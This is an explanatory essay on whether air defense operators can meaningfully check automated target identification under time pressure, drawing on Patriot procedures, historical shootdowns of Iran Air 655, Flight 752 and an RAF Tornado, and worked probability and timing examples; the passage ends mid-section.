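# Human triangulation of targets in automated air defense: can an operator's check be meaningful under time pressure?

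## How an automated air defense system engages a target, and what the operator does

Air defense systems protect troops, ships, bases and cities against aircraft, missiles and drones. A radar detects objects in the air, a computer works out what they probably are and which ones pose a threat, and a missile or gun destroys those selected for attack. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Most of the work between detection and launch is now automatic, but many systems still require an operator to confirm the target before launch, or allow the operator to stop the launch. Whether the operator can meaningfully check the target in the seconds or minutes available depends first on how the work is divided between the machine and the operator.

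Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system, is a convenient example because much of its procedure is public. Eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's online profile *Patriot*. Other systems divide the work differently. A sizable team in a warship's combat information center runs the U.S. Navy's Aegis, which links the ship's radars, computers and missiles. Russia's Tor, a short-range system, carries its radar, missiles and small crew on a single vehicle. Once the crew has switched them to automatic, close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, a ship's last defense against an incoming missile, can detect a target and fire on it without further human action.

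### The crew and its settings

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, a power plant, antennas, and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. During an air battle, the cabin is the only part of the battery with people in it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the original version of the system, puts an officer and an enlisted operator at two display consoles, with a third soldier on the radios. The manual assigns one console operator to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion post oversees up to six batteries. It has similar consoles but no radar, and it compares the batteries' reports and relays orders from higher headquarters.

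The crew exerts much of its influence before any aircraft appears. While preparing the system for action, the battalion and the battery load a database of the assets to defend, the corridors friendly aircraft should use, the zones they should avoid, and the criteria for telling friend from enemy. The software relies on these entries for everything it later does with a contact.

### From detection to launch

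The battery's radar searches its sector for aircraft by steering its beam electronically instead of rotating, and software directs the search. The operator can trim the search area, but the U.S. Army manual discourages this because any such change can only reduce coverage. The operator can also switch the radar off, but would then lose every target and any missile already in flight.

When the computer detects the aircraft, it opens a track, a running record of one airborne object's position, speed, height and course. The operator sees the track as a symbol on a screen and can select it to see its data. Once the track is stable, the battery reports it by data link to the battalion post, whose computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade. If it finds a match, the battery receives the identification history that the other units have already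 established, presumably including any mistakes they made. The operator can delete a track, but if the aircraft is still in the search area, the radar will probably find it again.

A jammed radar may get only the direction to an aircraft, not its distance. The battalion computer then combines directions from at least three batteries to locate the aircraft. The manual calls this triangulation, as in surveying. In a human check, triangulation more broadly means testing the system's assessment of a target against at least one source that could fail independently of the system.

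Some jammers return imitations of the radar's own pulse. The software can alert the operator to a possible imitation. The operator then calls up two traces of the radar return, compares them, and enters 0 for an ordinary echo, 1 for an imitation or 2 for "don't know". This is one of the few points in the sequence where a person looks at something close to the raw signal. The crew may turn the alerts off if they become a burden, and according to the manual, the system will perform no worse without them.

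The computer now has to attach two labels to the track. Classification labels the object as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on a radar's emissions), while identification labels its allegiance. A separate U.S. Army manual lists the two as distinct functions of the Patriot radar. Classification relies largely on movement. According to Bode and Watts, air defense radars generally work from an object's trajectory and velocity. A ballistic missile, for example, falls along a steep, fast arc that few aircraft could fly. The computer can therefore misclassify an object whose recorded movement happens to fit the pattern of another type.

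The system first tries to establish an aircraft's allegiance through identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. In the 1987 system the decisive exchange was Mode 4, an encrypted military mode. A valid Mode 4 reply immediately makes the track a "true friend", whatever label it had before. The operator can remove that label but cannot assign it manually. (Newer versions use a successor, Mode 5, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists among the improvements in a later Patriot upgrade.) A missing reply is much weaker evidence of allegiance, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner has no military code to send. The battalion can order a battery to repeat the query, and gets a warning if the exchange is still incomplete after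 four seconds.

Without a valid Mode 4 reply, identity in the automatic mode comes from a points score. The U.S. Army manual lists the criteria: whether the aircraft came from a friendly or a hostile area, whether it has entered a prohibited or restricted zone, whether it keeps to a safe-passage corridor and to the speed entered for friendly aircraft, whether it popped up suddenly, whether it is jamming, and how it answered the radio queries. Each criterion carries a fixed number of points, positive for behaving as a friend should and negative for a violation, and the computer adds them up:

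*S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ*

where each *w* is the weight of a criterion that applies to the track. A high enough total makes the aircraft a friend or assumed friend, a low enough one makes it hostile, and anything in between leaves it unknown. The computer repeats the sum every few seconds. The actual weights are classified. They come in three sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, and the crew can change the set in use but not the numbers inside it. It follows that the same flight path can earn an aircraft one identity on Monday and another on Tuesday, if somebody has switched the set overnight.

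The operator can overrule the score by pressing a switch marked friend, hostile or unknown. A label given by hand normally stands unless the aircraft gives a valid Mode 4 reply. The label also doesn't last when the operator marks a track "unknown", because the software then clears the old identity and works out a new one. If an operator does this because they doubt that a track is hostile, the software may apply the same criteria and label it hostile again a few seconds later. In automatic identification, the crew therefore has no lasting way to record that it is unsure about an aircraft.

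The next step is to determine whether the track is eligible, meaning that the system may attack it without a specific human order. Eligibility depends on the track's identity and on the weapons control status of the airspace it is in. Higher headquarters directs that status, and the operator sets it by switch or by zone.

| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
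| Any kind of friend | No automatic attack | No automatic attack | No automatic attack |
| Unknown | No automatic attack | No automatic attack | Automatic attack possible |
| Hostile | Manual attack only | Automatic attack possible | Automatic attack possible |

If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "tight". The operator can attack any track manually, but must first relabel friendly tracks and some unknown tracks as hostile.

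The software then assesses how much each eligible track threatens the battery or whatever it is defending, and puts the most threatening tracks in the to-be-engaged queue, which both consoles display. Weapon assignment pairs the target with a battery and a missile. At launch, the control station sends guidance data and timing to the launcher, which runs its countdown automatically. The radar picks up the missile in flight and steers it toward the target. Just before impact, the missile also relays what its own receiver detects to the ground computer, which uses this data to refine the missile's course. Afterwards, the system evaluates and records the result.

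### Approving a launch and vetoing one

Two settings, one for identification and one for engagement, determine how much of this runs without a person. A battery can identify tracks automatically but leave firing to a person, which was a normal way to run Patriot. In its manual, the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it was faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by hand, and because it freed operators to concentrate on special cases.

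In the semi-automatic engagement mode, the system ranks the targets in a queue, and the operator presses a switch to engage each one, mostly in the order given. When the battalion wants a battery to fire, the battalion operator also presses a switch, but this only produces an alert on the battery's console. The battery operator acknowledges the alert, which selects the target, and still has to press "engage". In the automatic mode, the system fires on targets itself, starting from the top of the queue. The crew mainly monitors, but it can override the system or attack other targets by hand.

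Older weapons were fully manual, with a gunner who found the aircraft, followed it and fired. In the more recent Army manual that Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes, manual mode means only that a person makes the decision to fire, while the machine still detects and tracks. This is close to what the 1987 manual called semi-automatic. The newer rules allow crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide (shooting down one's own or an ally's forces). For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose the mode, and the engagement is typically automatic. The classification of a track can therefore determine whether a person must make the decision to fire, because the system may automatically engage a contact labeled "anti-radiation missile" but not one labeled "aircraft".

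Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, puts the difference between the modes in terms of what happens by default. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode the system will not fire unless the operator authorizes it; the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode it will fire unless the operator halts it, and the operator is on the loop. Consider a crew that is confused, or busy with some other track. In the first case the aircraft flies on. In the second the crew shoots it down by doing nothing. (Even after launch, the operator can still choose to abort the missile in flight.)

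Some writers define "in the loop" more strictly. On a scale of human control that Bode and Watts adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, an operator who only approves a target the program has selected is on the loop. To be in the loop, the operator has to deliberate about the target or at least pick it from a list. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, required approval becomes a veto with a time limit. That claim about what operators manage to do under pressure needs its own evidence. The formal difference remains, because if the crew does nothing, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that only allows a veto fires.

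Hawley calls Patriot's automatic feature mostly an "all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which the operator can influence the engagement logic as it runs. The 1987 manual lists many switches, but most of them change what goes into that logic, such as a track's identity or the status of a zone. None of them lets the operator tell the computer that a particular case is ambiguous and should wait for a closer look.

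### Why armies automated the sequence

Early air defense had little to automate. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe gun crews who detected aircraft by eye and ear, fired on whatever threatened them, and relied on volume of fire. In the mid-1950s, the threat became long-range bombers carrying weapons of mass destruction, which had to be stopped far away with missiles too expensive to fire in quantity. Somebody had to choose the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each bomber, and coordinate with fighter aircraft that might be pursuing the same target. Over the following decades, the Army introduced computers to carry the data and, with a system called Missile Minder, to recommend which unit should engage which threat. In the early 1980s, Patriot moved part of that decision logic into the weapon itself so that its operators could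 handle more targets more quickly.

Navies had a similar problem at shorter range. Phalanx was developed after low-flying anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. According to Bode and Watts, the sinking added to worries that reaction times were no longer fast enough for the threat.

Automation went furthest in defense against ballistic missiles. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mostly automatic system was a reasonable choice for that job. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely, and Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode did not suit ordinary air threats. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not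 to use that mode. From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley is no enthusiast for the mode, but he accepts that these engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. This is a strong reason to automate defense against ballistic missiles, but it doesn't necessarily apply to slower aircraft.

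Over the same decades, the operator became a supervisor. Hawley and colleagues describe a shift from operating the weapon against one threat at a time to managing a pool of resources against many. A supervisor sets goals, watches the computer's report of what is happening, and steps in when something looks wrong. But the report comes from the same computer whose work the supervisor has to judge.

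Meaningful human control is the standard, disputed in its details, that people must have real and informed influence over the use of force. Article 36, a non-governmental organization, introduced the phrase in an April 2013 paper on British policy toward "killer robots", and it is now central to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts note that Article 36 offered the phrase to open a discussion, which helps to explain why states still read it differently. On the minimal reading, a machine must not apply force without any human control. A person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not supply that control. Later proposals also count limits on the weapon's design and on where and for how long it operates. By this broader standard, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such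 weapons, judged that Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome seem to pass, partly because a person can override them. Bode and Watts disagree, because they consider the operator's role during a particular attack decisive. The operator has to know how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation in the air, and be able to question the system's choice.

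## What it takes to confirm a target independently

An operator needs information from outside the system to question its choice of target. Bode and Watts ask that operators have additional sources, including intelligence, "beyond the system's output", so that they can triangulate its recommendations. The phrase "human triangulation" also appears in their account of Flight 752, a Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian Tor crew shot down over Tehran in January 2020. A Tor can read transponder signals automatically. An expert they quote says that if nobody cross-checks the result, everything becomes an enemy to the missile unless the crew can identify the aircraft by sight and stop the shot.

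Bode and Watts use "triangulation" without formally defining it, but its meaning in surveying is a good guide. A surveyor locates a hilltop where two compass bearings cross. A second bearing from the same point gives the same line. A bearing from another point doesn't help much if the compass is five degrees off, because both lines are then off by five degrees. For an air defense operator, a source is independent if the fault that misled the system would not affect that source. The source doesn't have to be perfect, and it can be on the same vehicle as the radar.

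### Rereading, asking and cross-checking

Crews can do three things that feel like checking. The simplest is to reread the display, which corrects the operator's reading mistakes. In July 1988 the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending toward the ship. The Pentagon's investigators found that the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, and that a key officer did not double-check. A second look would have caught that mistake, but if the display itself had been wrong, the operator would have read the same wrong value again.

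A colleague's second opinion can be a very useful check on how an operator interprets shared data. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data as the *Vincennes* through a data link, and he held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But if the track itself is false, two people looking at it can both be wrong, and each may become more confident because the other agrees.

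To find an error in shared data, someone has to consult a source that can fail independently of that data. Electronic specialists aboard the *Sides* also did this when they recognized the airliner's commercial transponder code. The code came from equipment aboard the airliner and did not depend on anyone's reading of its flight path, but they recognized it at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

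### What the sources show and how they fail

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes a series of studies of how U.S. Navy crews judge aircraft. The participants had worked in air defense aboard Aegis ships for three and a half years on average. The studies identified 18 cues, and a participant typically used 6 to 13 of them. The six that weighed most, in order, were where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air route, and its radar emissions.

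At least nine of the eighteen cues come from the same source, the radar's track of the aircraft, alone or combined with a map or an assumption about the aircraft's weapons: altitude, speed, course, range, closest point of approach, recent maneuvers, whether it is over land or water, whether it is near an air route, and whether it is close enough to attack. If the radar has confused two aircraft, all nine can be wrong together.

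These radar cues make up most of the flight profile. The profile is quick to read because the numbers are already on the screen, although an operator has to watch several updates to see whether an aircraft is climbing or turning. It distinguishes broad types of aircraft well, but is much less useful for telling a returning fighter from an attacking one, or an airliner from a military transport at a similar height and speed. Some experts whom Bode and Watts cite think the crew who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 probably mistook it for a military transport. The computer also used the profile to classify the target, so an operator who checks it is reassessing the same data, though perhaps with better judgment.

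Other sources depend on the aircraft answering. An encrypted IFF reply normally arrives within seconds. When none comes, the battery's own interrogator, which sends the query, may be at fault rather than the aircraft's transponder. Repeating the query helps if something briefly interrupted the signal, but if the interrogator is broken, every query will go unanswered.

A civil transponder answers air traffic control with a code, which shows that the aircraft is presenting itself as ordinary traffic. This is weaker evidence than an encrypted reply because a military pilot can also send a civil code. The signal takes almost no time, but recognizing it can take longer. About four minutes passed between Flight 655's appearance on radar and the launch, and the specialists on the *Sides* needed nearly all of that time.

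Radio warnings are probably the slowest of the sources that rely on an answer. The crew has to call on a frequency the pilot is monitoring, and the pilot has to realize that the call is for them, then reply or turn away. A reply can settle the matter, but silence has an "entirely ambiguous meaning", in the words of a study that Bode and Watts quote, because an airliner and an attacker might both ignore the call, and a cruise missile has no pilot to answer it. The *Vincennes* crew took silence as a sign of hostile intent, but later reports suggest that the Iranian pilot was probably not listening on those channels.

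Flight plans show which aircraft should be where. Comparing a track with a plan takes moments if air traffic control has already sent the plan to the crew, and probably minutes if somebody has to call for it. An airliner may not match its plan because it is running late or flying around a storm, and a military flight may not appear in the civil plans at all. The crew may also not have the plans. A Tor typically works outside the wider radar network, and the Tehran crew appears to have had no reliable picture of the known traffic. Even so, one expert thought that Flight 752's speed, altitude and position in a civil corridor should have been enough to identify it.

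A corridor drawn on the operator's screen provides a less independent check than a flight plan. Patriot's software gives an aircraft points for keeping to a safe-passage corridor, so an operator who looks at the corridor is relying on the same data as the computer. If someone loaded the wrong boundaries, the score and the operator's check will both be wrong.

Expected traffic can also make a hostile aircraft look friendly. In January 2024 a drone killed U.S. troops at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that the defenders may have taken it for an American drone returning to base. Being over friendly territory doesn't reliably protect an aircraft either. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in what the U.S. military called an "apparent friendly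 fire incident", according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. That early report doesn't establish the cause, so it is little help in determining which identification source failed, if any did.

Radio emissions are more useful than their sixth place in the Navy crews' ranking might suggest. When an aircraft switches on its radar, a separate receiver can pick up the signal, and the signal's characteristics often narrow down the type of radar and hence the aircraft carrying it. *User interface design and evaluation of a shipboard electronic warfare console* (1993), a Virginia Tech study, tested redesigns of a U.S. Navy console that gives operators a bearing and threat information for each radar it detects. The receiver can work as soon as the aircraft transmits, but the operator still has to match the signal to a track, and a bearing without a distance may fit several. Different air forces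 may also use the same radar, and the receiver detects nothing if the pilot keeps the radar off.

Another unit's track can help if that unit observed the aircraft with its own sensors. A data link delivers the track almost at once, but it may also carry identity labels, as Patriot's does. Three units that show "hostile" may all be repeating one unit's judgment, so the operator has to find out how the other unit identified the aircraft. The operator can ask by voice, but that takes longer and the call may not get through. The Tor crew in Tehran tried to ask its superiors for authorization and couldn't reach them, because of either jamming or heavy traffic on the network.

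### The camera on the Crotale

A camera gives the operator a different kind of evidence. The Crotale, a French short-range system that carries its sensors and missiles on one vehicle, has an infrared camera as well as radar. Thales' *Crotale*, a promotional article by the manufacturer, quotes the company's air defense sales manager on the difference. With radar, he says, "you don't know what it is", only whether it is following the flight plan. With the camera, the operator can see whether the object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, and can distinguish a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. (Finland is one of the system's users.)

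He has a product to sell, but his point is sound. Radar measures where an object is and how it moves, while the camera shows its heat and outline. A bug in the classification software or a failed IFF set doesn't change an aircraft's outline. If the radar produces a track where there is no aircraft, the camera should show empty sky.

The camera is not wholly independent of the radar, though. According to Army Recognition's *Crotale NG New Generation*, the daylight camera that accompanies the infrared one has a field of view 2.4 degrees wide. That covers about 420 meters at 10 kilometers, so something has to point the camera at the target, probably the radar. If the radar points it at the wrong aircraft in a close group, the operator will see a clear image of that aircraft instead of the target.

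The claim about Finnish and Russian aircraft also has limits. An aircraft's outline can reveal its model, but the model shows which side it belongs to only where the two sides fly different ones. Russia and Ukraine both fly the MiG-29. Cloud and haze can hide the target altogether, and distance blurs it. Army Recognition gives detection ranges of up to 19 kilometers for the infrared camera and 15 for the daylight one, but detecting a target may mean only noticing a warm spot. Recognizing the model takes more detail, so the target must be closer. A jet flying straight in at 250 meters per second takes 32 seconds to get from 19 kilometers to 11, the minimum figure Thales gives for the missile's reach. For part of that time, the picture may be too coarse to show the model.

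Armada International's *Finnish Defence Forces performed a successful live firing of their Thales Crotale* describes the image as real-time and immediately available, in language close to a sales brochure. Even if the image appears at once, a person needs time to look at it. MilitaryLeak (2018) puts the Crotale's typical reaction time at six seconds from first detection to launch, with every step from detection to tracking automated. A crew that studies the image before firing will probably take longer than that.

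### When one fault spoils several pieces of evidence

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once. A single cause can also make several pieces of evidence misleading. Suppose a crew sees a track that has given no IFF reply and is flying in a threatening way, fast and low toward the battery. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system.

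In this simplified example, one track in ten is hostile and the rest are friendly military aircraft, so the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 9 before the crew considers its IFF response or profile. A hostile aircraft is silent on IFF with probability 0.99. A friendly one is silent with probability 0.05, because its transponder is off or broken. A hostile aircraft has a threatening profile with probability 0.9, and a friendly one with probability 0.1.

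Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. For each piece of evidence, the crew divides its probability if the aircraft is hostile by its probability if the aircraft is friendly, and multiplies the odds by the result:

*odds of hostile = (1/9) × (0.99/0.05) × (0.9/0.1) = (1/9) × 19.8 × 9 = 19.8*

Odds of 19.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 19.8/20.8, or about 95 percent. The multiplication is valid only if transponder silence and flight profile are independent among hostile aircraft and among friendly ones. For friendly aircraft, this means that those with dead transponders must not be more likely than the rest to fly in a threatening way. Battle damage could easily violate that assumption, since a damaged aircraft may lose its transponder and take the shortest way home.

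Now suppose the battery's own IFF set is broken. Every aircraft is silent, so silence has probability 1 whether the aircraft is hostile or friendly, and the factor of 19.8 becomes 1:

*odds of hostile = (1/9) × 1 × 9 = 1*

The probability that the target is hostile falls to 50 percent. A crew that fires in the first situation hits a friend about once in 21 shots, compared with one in two in the second. If nothing warns the crew of the fault, its screen looks the same in both situations.

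| Situation | Odds of hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Silence, with a working IFF set | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Silence and threatening profile, with a working IFF set | 19.8 to 1 | 95% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the set is broken | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| The same, with a set known to be broken | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If a crew queries the aircraft again and counts the second silence as fresh evidence, it multiplies the odds by 19.8 again and gets a probability of 99.7 percent. If the crew's set is broken, the correct probability is still 50 percent. The crew would use those seconds better by querying an aircraft it already knows to be friendly. If that aircraft is also silent, the fault is probably in the crew's own equipment.

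An independent source helps, but the crew also has to know how far to trust the evidence it already has. Suppose a camera identifies both friendly and hostile aircraft correctly nine times out of ten, and it correctly shows two crews a friendly model. A crew that knows its IFF set is broken lowers its estimate of the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 50 percent to 10 percent, and should hold fire. A crew that still trusts its set lowers its estimate only from 95 percent to 69 percent, and may well shoot.

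Silence is even weaker evidence when airliners are present, because they never answer a military query. If airliners made up a third of the non-hostile aircraft in the example, silence would multiply the odds that an aircraft is hostile by only 2.7, even with a working set. Warnings from headquarters change the starting odds. Iran's air defense network told the Tor crew several times that cruise missiles were on the way. If such a warning raised the starting odds to 1 to 1, a threatening profile alone would bring the probability to 90 percent. The warning would make every aircraft in the sky more suspect at once, even if it were false.

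*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that failed equipment contributed to the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shooting down a U.S. Navy fighter in December 2024. Conservative Free Press' *Navy's Shocking Mistake*, a much weaker source, lists IFF among the ship's degraded systems.

### A working test

An operator's check of a target is real if the operator has an independent source, time to consult it, the ability to interpret it, and the power to act on it. This test is narrower than the standard Bode and Watts set for meaningful human control, which they argue operators often cannot meet. It concerns only whether a person could discover that the system is wrong about a particular aircraft and respond.

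A crew can judge whether a check is independent by asking what single fault would cause errors in both the system and the check. They can do much of this before a battle by tracing each item on the display back to its sensor or database and seeing which items would go wrong together.

The operator has until the last moment when a launch would still work to notice that the track needs a check, obtain the evidence and understand it. The crew of the *Sides* recognized Flight 655's transponder code too late to help the people aboard.

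Interpretation is hard, even for experienced people. In the studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarize, Navy personnel began with a hypothesis about the kind of aircraft and then examined the cues that went with it. When the data conflicted with the hypothesis, the researchers found no evidence that participants switched to another one. Participants fitted the data into the hypothesis they had, and in about 36 percent of these cases they explained the conflict, for example by suggesting another cause for the odd reading or guessing what the pilot intended.

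An operator who has decided that a track is hostile could therefore see a civil code and conclude that the enemy is in disguise, which would sometimes be true. The studies measured threat ratings, not decisions to fire. A single conflicting value in one of the six main cues was often enough to change a rating, so participants did take contrary evidence into account. But they tended to revise how dangerous they thought the aircraft was without reconsidering its identity.

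Finally, the operator has to be able to act on a doubt. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to be able to withhold approval without proving that the aircraft is friendly, and in automatic mode, to stop the launch in time. The doubt also has to stay in effect longer than an "unknown" label did in the 1987 Patriot software. And the operator has to be able to start an engagement as well as stop one, because the system may mistake an attacking drone for a friendly one.

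All four conditions have to hold at once, and whether they do depends on the engagement as well as the equipment. A Crotale crew might meet them against a slow helicopter in clear air, but an hour later, under low cloud, might have no useful picture to check the radar against.

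## How much time the operator has

An operator's check has to fit inside the engagement window, the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which a launch can still stop it. Suppose a target flies straight at the defender at speed *v*. The radar detects it at range *D*, and the defender must hit it no closer than range *K*. The interceptor's average speed is *m*. The target reaches *K* after (*D* − *K*)/*v* seconds, and the interceptor needs *K*/*m* seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier:

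*latest launch after detection = (D − K)/v − K/m*

If a system has a detection range of 25 kilometers and a minimum range of 5 kilometers, a jet flying at 300 meters per second covers the 20 kilometers between them in 66.7 seconds. An interceptor averaging 700 meters per second needs 7.1 seconds to reach the minimum range, so the crew must launch within about 60 seconds of detection. Against a supersonic missile flying at 900 meters per second, the crew has about 15 seconds. The missile is three times as fast as the jet but leaves the crew only a quarter of the time, because the interceptor's flight takes 7.1 seconds in both cases.

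The operator gets only part of this time, because the radar needs several updates to form a stable track, the computer has to classify the track, and the launcher has to prepare. If those steps take ten seconds in total, the operator has 50 seconds for the jet and 5 for the missile.

A crew that wants time for a second shot in case the first one misses has to fire even earlier. If it takes five seconds to notice a miss and launch again, the first interceptor has to leave within 42 seconds of detecting the jet. A second shot at the missile is impossible, because even an interceptor fired at the instant of detection meets the missile after 15.6 seconds, and by then it is too late to launch another.

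Doubling the interceptor's speed gives the crew only 3.6 more seconds, while doubling the detection range to 50 kilometers gives them 83 more seconds against the jet and 28 more against the missile. But the horizon limits detection range, even for a better radar. Over flat ground, an antenna 5 meters high can detect an aircraft flying at 15 meters only within about 25 kilometers. Radar also can't detect an aircraft before it takes off. Bode and Watts note that the long-range radar of the Aegis system was meant to give crews more time for judgment, but that the *Vincennes* lost this advantage by operating close to an airfield.

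### Where the reported times come from

Bode and Watts write that the Tor crew in Tehran had about ten seconds to interpret its radar data. The figure comes from a news conference that Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the aerospace commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, gave on January 11, 2020, and news outlets reported his words differently. ABS-CBN's *Iran missile operator who downed Ukrainian jet acted alone* reports that the operator had ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Ukrinform's *Iranian military says requested no-fly zone before downing Ukrainian plane* reports that he waited ten seconds for a reply from his commanders. Kyiv Post's *Iran explains why it shot down Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes Hajizadeh as saying five seconds. Hajizadeh was explaining why his force had killed 176 people, so he had a motive to make the time sound short.

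The investigators' timestamps suggest a longer interval. According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the operator detected the aircraft at 02:43:56 UTC, tried to report it at 02:44:21 and fired at 02:44:41, 45 seconds after detection. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, which draws on Iran's later final report, gives 43 seconds. The Iranian investigators allow an error of three seconds in each time, so the two figures are consistent. In both accounts, 20 seconds passed between the attempted call and the launch, although the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator made the call.

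The operator fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first, and security-camera footage supports that interval. He evidently believed he could still stop the target well over a minute after detecting it. If he was right, he could have taken another half-minute to check before firing the first missile.

Bode and Watts also cite an equipment website for the claim that a Tor can go from identifying a target to launching in as little as eight seconds. That figure is the system's reaction time, not the time the operator has to decide. A faster system allows a longer check because the crew can decide later. If the crew must launch within 60 seconds, it can deliberate for up to 52 seconds when the system needs 8 seconds to launch, but only up to 40 when it needs 20.

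In March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). This is the best-documented figure for Patriot. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, which makes its finding a much better source than a news conference, but the published summary doesn't explain how the board calculated the minute.

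Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan give a much shorter figure in a draft book chapter, *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. They write that a Patriot operator in automatic mode has approximately 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They cite a 2003 Army document for another claim in the same passage, but it is unclear whether the 15-second figure also comes from that document. The two Patriot figures can both be right, because the 15 seconds is the time to veto an engagement the computer has already chosen, and the other figure is the time one crew had to make a decision.

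| System and target | Reported time | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor, airliner mistaken for a cruise missile | 5 or 10 seconds | Time to decide, or wait for a reply | Press accounts of one news conference |
| Tor, same engagement | 43 to 45 seconds | Detection to first launch | Government of Canada; Iran's Civil Aviation Organization |
| Tor, in general | 8 seconds | Fastest identification to launch | Website cited by Bode and Watts |
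| Crotale, in general | 6 seconds | Typical detection to launch | MilitaryLeak |
| Patriot, jet mistaken for an anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | Time to decide | Ministry of Defence |
| Patriot, automatic mode | About 15 seconds | Time to veto | Cummings and colleagues |
| Aegis, airliner mistaken for a fighter | About 4 minutes | First radar contact to decision to fire | Bode and Watts |

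### What fits into the window

The captain of the *Vincennes* had about four minutes, which the Pentagon's investigators called "an extremely short decision window". Whether a window is long enough depends on which checks the operator needs to make and whether the information is already on the screen or someone has to ask for it. Militaries publish few timings for these checks, so the following entries are rough estimates.

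| Check | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the IFF query | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the track with a flight plan already on screen | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Look through a camera already pointed at the target | Barely, in clear air | Yes, in clear air | Yes, in clear air |
| Ask another unit how it identified the track | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Warn the pilot by radio and wait for a response | No | Perhaps | Yes |
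| Call air traffic control for a flight plan | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |

In 15 seconds, an operator can consult one source that is ready to use, and probably can't consult anyone outside the vehicle. Writing about the Patriot veto, Cummings and colleagues similarly consider 15 seconds too short to deal with false targets and also establish by any other means of communication whether an aircraft is friendly. In a minute, an operator might manage two or three quick checks, or one conversation if the other person answers immediately. If the checks are made one after another, a crew that spends 40 seconds waiting for a pilot to answer has only 20 seconds left for anything else.

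The operator also has to work out what is happening before checking anything. After the 2003 shootdowns, a U.S. Army general described the job to Hawley's organization as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If that first step takes 15 seconds of the minute, 45 seconds are left for the check.

A crew can save time by doing some of the work before the window opens. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no data link to its battalion because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. According to an article on the Australian Army's website The Cove, a linked crew could have known that the Tornado was one of a pair and was following the published airspace rules, and that the other aircraft's IFF was working. With this information on the display, the crew would have needed only seconds to notice that a supposed missile was flying alongside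 a friendly jet.

Similarly, an Iranian military coordination center received Flight 752's request for clearance about 20 minutes before the Tor detected the airliner. Someone needed to tell the Tor's crew about the upcoming takeoff before those 45 seconds began, but the Canadian investigators could not establish whether anyone did.

An operator can sometimes learn more by watching the track for longer. The British board concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting can correct a label that the computer based on a few seconds of flight, though it is not triangulation, because the new data come from the same radar. But the board noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

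### Several targets at once

The discussion so far assumes that each operator has only one target. When several arrive together, the operator has to divide the window between them. In the earlier example, five jets appearing at once leave about 12 seconds for each, and five supersonic missiles leave 3 seconds for each.

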